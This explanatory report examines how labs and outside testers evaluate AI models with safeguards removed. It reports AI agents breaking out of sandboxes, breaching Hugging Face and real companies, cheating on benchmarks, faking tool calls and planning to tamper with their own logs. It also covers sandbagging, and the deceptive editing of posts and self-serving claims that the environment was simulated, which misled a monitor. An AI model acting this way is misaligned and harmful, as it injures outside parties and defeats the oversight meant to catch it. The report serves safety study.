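Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Dangerous questions are awkward for the purpose, since few people can judge whether an answer about weapons is correct, and outside researchers seldom have an unrestricted version to compare with. The team got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They took versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, made them decline school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, then applied eight known jailbreaks and checked the answers. Since the original models would answer the same questions freely, the researchers knew what the score should have been. They defined the jailbreak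 tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The calculation includes only the questions that the model answered under the jailbreak, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25%.

The worst jailbreak in the study reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school math problems, but one jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. A tester who saw that score would conclude that the model could barely do arithmetic. Other jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy, but some of them seldom worked. One of these got the model to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one setting.

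Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so a tester can't use success rates to pick a method that preserves accuracy. The loss wasn't smaller in larger models or consistently greater on harder problems. It also appeared with a company's own safeguards. The researchers rewrote mathematics problems to mention bombs and other alarming subjects so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. Two jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy was as much as 26% lower than on equally odd problems about unicorns and magic potions.

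These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. AgentHarm, an earlier study that Nikolić and colleagues cite, found that jailbroken agents lost little of their ability to carry out multi-step tasks, though it used a single jailbreak. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a jailbreak that damages a model's answers makes the model look weaker than it is. A refusal causes the same error, but the tester can see it. Nikolić and colleagues therefore ask developers to give researchers versions without refusal training.

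The problem may have affected the gpt-oss study too. Some of the rival models refused its long-form biology questions, so Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers. They then compared the scores with those of a gpt-oss model that no longer refused. If the jailbreaks reduced the rivals' accuracy, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative strength. The researchers acknowledge a related bias, since they gave only their own model the extra training.

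### Recovering abilities that a model hides

A model could also sandbag, meaning do badly on purpose while appearing to try, which is harder to spot than a refusal. Removing refusals wouldn't necessarily stop sandbagging, so researchers have tested whether further training would.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good examples of the task, without the password, often fully restored the hidden ability. Training on one hidden ability could also unlock others, including some behind different passwords. But the method needed good examples, which testers may be unable to supply if a model's hidden abilities exceed their own.

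Results from later experiments conflict on how reliably training recovers hidden capabilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a technique that changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Across eleven password-locked models, the technique did as well as further training. On two locked versions of Mistral 7B that other researchers had released, it closed 99% and 94% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, but only 44% on a version of Google's Gemma 2.

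*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports much poorer results from training. In one password-locked Mistral model, retraining all the weights brought accuracy to only 17.8%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought it to 51.4%. In another model, whose abilities were hidden by a different technique, retraining did better than the five examples, reaching 58.4% compared with 26.8%. Results also varied between repeated training runs on the same model, in one case by 17 points either way.

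A tester would need to try several methods, because nobody knows in advance how a real model might hide an ability. A tester who can only send prompts to a helpful-only model can give it worked examples but can't retrain it or change its internal signals. These experiments used fairly small models that researchers had locked deliberately. It is unknown whether the same methods would recover abilities as easily from a leading model that learned to sandbag in ordinary training.

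### What a helpful-only result can miss

On some tests, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower than the released one. A helpful-only model could therefore score just below a danger threshold when the released model would score just above it. For tests with few refusals, running both versions and taking the higher score is a sensible precaution. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

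Cheating can cause much larger errors than these. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final version and a railfree one. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those runs, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

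METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Access to a version that never refuses didn't help, because refusals weren't the problem. Other test designers have tried to prevent this kind of error. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits, a solution counts only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

A model may also change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI used another model to read GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning and found that Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it was being evaluated. Some of this is harmless, but a model that guesses a test's purpose can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Refusal training doesn't cause this behaviour, so a version without that training wouldn't obviously avoid the problem.

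Sometimes the test is too crude for the extra access to help. On Anthropic's influence-campaign test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because models were reaching the top of the scale and the people they had to persuade were simulated. Only trials with human participants can address whether a high score means the model would actually help a real person.

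### When the safeguarded model is enough

A tester can often tell from the safeguarded model's scores whether a helpful-only model is needed. If the safeguarded model already scores above the danger threshold, removing its refusals would only raise the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on a virology test for which OpenAI sets a threshold of 31%, so it passed the threshold despite any refusals. It scored 96.7% on OpenAI's hacking challenges, so removing refusals could have raised that score by at most 3.3 points.

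Refusals also don't affect whether a model reaches the threshold if its score would stay below it even with every refused question counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, against a threshold of 54%, so refusals could have mattered only if it had refused more than a tenth of the questions. A helpful-only version is worth the risk mainly when the threshold lies between the two limits, as in the example of 42% and 72%, or when an early refusal ends a long task and leaves nothing to score.

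This rule works only if the tester can see the refusals. GPT-5.5 often gave a vague, high-level answer to a dangerous question instead of refusing, and an automatic grader could easily record that as a lack of knowledge. Running a small sample of the questions on a helpful-only model, perhaps on the developer's premises, would show whether this is happening before the developer shares that model for the full test.

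To learn how the public product behaves, testers need the model with its safeguards on. SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests after launch, because OpenAI had turned off the classifiers for the assessment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio waited until after the limited release to run the same kind of test. With its safeguards in place, the model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse more than 90%.

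## Studies that gave people models without safeguards

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Usually one group has the model and the internet, another has only the internet, and experts grade the work of both. If the model's safeguards are off, the trial also gives outsiders access to an unusually dangerous version, often for days at a time.

Few developers run these trials. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have run one, but this count omits a trial that OpenAI ran in 2024. Outside the companies, the research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

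| Trial | People with the model | People with only the internet | Time | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8–10 novices | 8–10 | Up to two days | "Safeguards removed" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 12 biologists with doctoral training | 6 | 16 hours | Helpful-only model |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | 7 chemists with doctorates | 3 | Not stated | Helpful-only model |
| Active Site, run in 2025 | 77 novices | 76 | 39 four-hour sessions | Safety classifiers |

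### Plans on paper

In the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% (±13 points), the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic divided one average by the other, which gave an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided beforehand that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out danger and released Opus 4 with stricter protections.

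That caution was reasonable, because a small change in either group's score can change the ratio a lot. If the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 3.15. At the extremes of both margins, the uplift ranges from about 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both of Anthropic's thresholds.

By 2026 Anthropic was recruiting people with far more training. To test Mythos Preview, it had biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence write a laboratory protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. According to Anthropic, people with the helpful-only model made 4.3 of these mistakes on average and did significantly better than the internet-only group. The best protocol had two mistakes. Anthropic had said it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

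Some of the trial's other results show how unreliable comparisons between such small groups are. The ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, while ten people in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been worse at the task, but the difference could also be due to chance or to the earlier group having four days to finish instead of three.

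Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. This trial had no internet-only group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

Anthropic reports that chemists with Mythos 5 did significantly better than those without it, although the comparison group had only three people. In a separate exercise, five teams each planned a biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced model user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

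Studies with larger groups can still give unclear results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier trials, including OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. Some participants used a research variant with fewer guardrails. OpenAI found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

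Government results are harder to find. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024, but it gives Anthropic only high-level findings, and Anthropic doesn't publish them.

### Work in a laboratory

To test whether AI models help people carry out laboratory work, and not only plan it, Active Site gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together resemble the work of building a virus. Everyone worked with harmless materials and without instruction. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues say these models had no safety classifiers enabled but don't mention any change to the trained refusals, so these novices probably had access to the released models with only the classifiers turned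 off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The group with models appeared to make more partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

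The trial was too small for such a difficult project. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

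### What people reveal that automated tests miss

Automated tests can show that a model is able to answer correctly, but a person still has to ask the right question and notice when the answer is wrong. The novices in Active Site's study often failed at this. The models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

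The same gap appears in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. An automated test of the models would therefore have overstated what these novices could achieve, though it might fairly indicate what a more skilled user could get from the same model.

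Trials also show what people can do without AI, which experts had predicted poorly. Forecasters had expected 12% of Active Site's internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers wrote that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the result and each other's predictions.

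Developers now depend heavily on these studies. Models outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, so a benchmark can rarely show that a model is safe. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons expertise, MCNAIR concluded that most of the case rested on tests run by people.

Anthropic calls its text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence. A high score for a written plan is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but a low score can also understate the risk, because a determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model that participants had for 16 hours.

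The results of slow trials also go out of date. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and their finding about Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 is weak evidence about the models available in December. Anthropic's trials are quick enough to inform a release, but this speed comes from using short tasks, small groups and early copies of the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic didn't directly compare the helpful-only copy that participants used with the final version.

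### Screening and supervision

Anthropic has published little about how it selects and monitors participants. It recruited people for the Opus 4 trial through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply contractors to AI companies. Participants used the model through Claude.ai, which Anthropic hosts. Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't mention background checks, supervision or confidentiality agreements. In a post about its earlier planning trials, Anthropic called the people who were given the model without safeguards "trusted parties".

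Active Site published much more. An independent ethics board approved the trial, and participants gave written consent and completed safety training. They could use the models only during study hours, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, while software recorded their activity. The researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help, but this would also have made dangerous answers harder to pass on. An advisory board that included national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it.

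The eligibility rules covered age, English, availability, laboratory experience and willingness to follow safety rules, but included no check on a person's background or motives. That seems proportionate for harmless tasks and models that probably still had their trained refusals, but it would be weak screening for a weapons task with a helpful-only model.

In the largest trial, which Gupta and colleagues report, Amazon had 527 participants plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Gupta and colleagues don't say which safeguards the pre-release model had, so it isn't confirmed that the model lacked them. Amazon recorded applicants' citizenship and their military and other affiliations, then checked by hand that each had the right level of knowledge. Each facilitator supervised roughly 5 to 15 people. Participants knew the model only as "FarSite", which hid the developer's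 name.

Even with these precautions, the trial's output still needs protection. Amazon's participants wrote more than 350 attack plans with the model's help, and dozens of outside experts then graded them. Someone who stole the best plans could use them without access to the model. Participants also remember what they learned, even after a developer closes their accounts.

None of these accounts reports any misuse or leak, but that is only modest reassurance, because Active Site last followed up on the final day of its trial and the accounts of the other trials don't describe any later checks. The risk may also be growing as trials become more informative. A novice who has a helpful-only model for two days probably can't do much with it, but a chemist with a doctorate might, which is why developers want to test such people.

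### Whether a safer version would do

For some questions, giving testers a harmless task works at least as well as removing the model's safeguards. Anthropic paired six biologists with experienced model users and gave each pair 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The task was unlikely to trigger refusals, so Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 instead of a helpful-only copy. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, which suggests the model made up for missing expertise. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

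Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 might help with novel weapons. The harmless exercise was therefore more revealing than the trials in which people used a helpful-only model to plan attacks. But the exercise was small, and when Anthropic repeated it for Mythos 5.1 with five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'.

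Harmless tasks leave out the parts of an attack that have no innocent equivalent, such as acquiring restricted materials without attracting attention. This omission is serious because the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5 named acquisition and operational security among the areas where it helped most. That kind of help is hard to measure without a helpful-only model.

People can sometimes get what they need from a model with safeguards. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards. But that study used models from 2025, and Anthropic says refusals lowered performance in its human trials for Mythos 5.1. When a model refuses often during a trial, nobody can separate the effect of the safeguards from the model's ability afterwards.

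According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic ran a trial in 2024 that used both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Claude 3, with 30 experts in three groups. It found no significant uplift. Even if the helpful-only version was somewhat more useful, a trial with so few people in each group would probably have missed the difference.

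## Tests in which the model itself caused harm

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real computers or people during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were trying to complete exercises, and nobody was misusing them. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block help with hacking, but no developer or investigator has identified any of the models as helpful-only. Most still had their refusal training, which did not prevent the attacks.

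| Tests | Safeguards off | Internet access | When the testers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests, July 2026 | Classifiers, production system prompt, automatic review of risky actions | Blocked, but agents broke out | 8 days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environments, from January 2026 | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Open by mistake | Up to seven months later |
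| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Developers' cyber classifiers | Open by choice | 3 days after the activity began |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, an agent must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it runs this benchmark without its production classifiers to find out the most a model can do. The agents also lacked the system prompt and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

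The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they could reach an internal store of software packages. In May, agents in training runs had discovered that they could use the store to leave each other notes and get online. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security tool flagged an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it had found and let its cyber evaluations resume on 7 July.

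Agents were back on the internet the next day. On 10 July, one of them found leaked login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied production credentials and some private data. They also broke into a cloud application run by a customer of another company and used it as a base for the attack.

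Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its systems on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and told the public on 21 July. By then, agents in another run had gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own cloud environment. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

### What outside investigators found

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI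 had trained to be very persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw is unusable in 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found the package store and other agents.

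Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained the flags, so they didn't submit them. OpenAI's setup had no such judge, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the judge they expected. METR concludes that they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for the answers.

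The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. At least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls an agent had successfully faked. METR saw only small tests of this technique, all aimed at the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers.

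OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. It limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the main research model, or assess whether safeguards would have worked, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main research model had been trained. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

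The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR says it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. At first, OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis. OpenAI then gave the team access to Sol with those classifiers turned off, which METR calls crucial, and to a railfree version for some of the work. Models without safeguards can therefore also help investigate a model's harmful behaviour, and this use doesn't require an agent with access to outside systems.

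### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from the outside testing firm Irregular.

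The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Anthropic's prompts told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and put no limits on where they could look for the flag. The models did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until the review.

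Anthropic says the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, but they had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions.

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke into that company's systems, where it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real in all four, but it never stopped for that reason. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

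Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the test, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

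An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. The July review had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

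Irregular has said little in public. In a statement that appears in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it called for more carefully controlled test environments and promised a white paper.

### AISI's open internet connection

UK AISI is the clearest case of an outside tester running the whole test. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

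In the most serious run, Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages and accounts for other agents working on the same exercise, which later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance kept an attempt from succeeding.

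AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It did not report changing the models' trained refusals.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. In Anthropic's first review, only six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted lesser actions as well as successful intrusions, and every one of its runs combined a hard task with an open connection, which was probably rare in Anthropic's sample. A developer that sees a very low rate across all its tests could easily underestimate the danger in the few that give a model both a motive and an opportunity.

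### Missing refusals and filters

The incidents are weak evidence about helpful-only models, since none has been confirmed to involve one. OpenAI's research model is the least certain case. METR understood that it wasn't helpful-only, but OpenAI says its research models often lack some of the safety training that its public models receive. Anthropic's models had safety training, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the publicly available model with its classifiers off and other safeguards reduced.

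Refusal training is poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm. A model that refuses to help criminals should still agree to an authorised hacking exercise, and an action that is legitimate in the exercise can be a crime outside it. Mythos 5 had identified its plan as wrong on the real internet, but its safety training failed to stop it because the model had concluded, or at least claimed, that the internet was fake.

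Filters would have done more to prevent the harm. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk work on ExploitGym. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 on its three original incidents and found that they would have blocked all of them. The absence of these filters helps explain the harm, but turning them back on isn't practical in a capability evaluation, because they would probably block much of the authorised hacking too.

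A system prompt may be a better compromise. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could reduce this behaviour more than 100-fold. OpenAI's prompts for its coding product encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, but such instructions needn't prevent it from attacking an authorised target.

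OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the figure shows how large the fall can be rather than its usual size. The prompt and the harness changed together, so their separate effects are unclear. OpenAI had stopped running the main research model by 25 July, so the experiments may have used other models. OpenAI doesn't report whether the production setup lowered ExploitGym scores, which is what a tester would most need to know.

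This cause is much the same when an outsider runs the test. OpenAI turned off its filters for tests by its own staff for the same reason that AISI asked developers to turn off theirs. The risk could be greater if the outsider received a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training. When Anthropic added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A helpful-only version might lose some of that restraint, but these investigations don't show whether it would.

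### Missing monitoring

OpenAI now has software that checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour during training and evaluations. It says that if the software had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Staff had already seen warning signs in May, June and early July, and the tests had continued or resumed each time.

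OpenAI's new procedures address this weakness as well. The most serious alerts go at any hour to staff who can end the run. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop a run automatically when nobody responds.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap in the company's earlier security work, which had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now runs a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

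This kind of monitoring has a large advantage over ordinary misuse filters because it can let a model attack the authorised target without restriction and intervene only when the model goes beyond that target. The monitor might end some legitimate runs by mistake, but the tester can still measure the model's ability while watching what it does.

Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a separate monitor, designed to review models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's persistent claims that its surroundings were simulated led this monitor to conclude that the attack did no real harm. A monitor that also checks network traffic has evidence that doesn't depend on the model's claims.

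Outside testing makes gaps in monitoring more likely. The developer can record a hosted model's inputs and outputs, but the tester controls the machines the agent acts on and sees their network traffic. Each may assume the other is watching. If a developer has agreed not to keep the inputs and outputs, as OpenAI does for some evaluators, it can't search them later as Anthropic did.

Even so, the outside tester, AISI, noticed trouble fastest in these cases. Its security team spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test and has since said it will add some. A smaller firm without a security team might not have noticed the problem.

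### Faulty sandboxes

The three organisations had different problems with containment. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Irregular's environment had an open connection that should have been closed. The sandbox at AISI kept agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, but the institute had chosen to let them use the internet. The institute admits that it should have reconsidered this choice sooner as models improved.

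Involving an outsider contributed directly to the Irregular incidents, because one company wrote the prompts, another built the environment, and neither checked that they matched. A developer working alone can make the same mistake, but dividing the work creates more opportunities for it. Unknown software flaws are a danger wherever a test is run, although a large developer can usually spend more on finding them.

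Outside testing also has one advantage for containment, because under hosted access an agent that escapes from the tester's sandbox isn't already inside the network that holds the model's weights. Anthropic says the evaluations with Irregular had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were close to the company's own infrastructure and eventually took over part of it.

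OpenAI responded by blocking ExploitGym and shutting down the research model and its derivatives. It now requires risky code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. High-risk tests can no longer reach the live internet, even indirectly, though some may use stored copies of web pages.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the following practices, which it says it also follows itself:

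- Run tests in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Check that each task has a solution.
- State the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope.

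By September Anthropic was calling these measures requirements. They would have addressed most of the known faults in the Irregular and AISI tests. The instruction to check that a solution exists is also relevant to OpenAI's case and to AISI's, where a faulty prompt sometimes led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But in some of AISI's runs, agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise within them.

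The changes limit what testers can measure. Outsiders couldn't run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models during the pause, and tests without internet access can't reveal everything a real attacker could do with an agent. AISI plans finer network controls that allow some internet access, and now expects its staff to justify each decision to grant it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer AISI's standard practice.

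### Misaligned aims

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. It withdrew that judgement in September, after more thorough experiments. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

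AISI's own researchers reached a similar view of their incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

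Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. But the models had too little concern for anyone they might harm in the process. OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute some of this behavior to training. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems increased during one of the training runs behind its research model, because the model was sometimes rewarded for it. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, the model attacked simulated outside companies.

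In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Having an outsider test a model doesn't change its training, so it doesn't make the model more misaligned, but the outsider can be less prepared than the developer. OpenAI had months of records of agents misusing its package store, which an outsider would have known about only if OpenAI had told them. Outside tests can also reveal problems the developer has missed. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and AISI's test exposed it in a setting that Anthropic hadn't designed.

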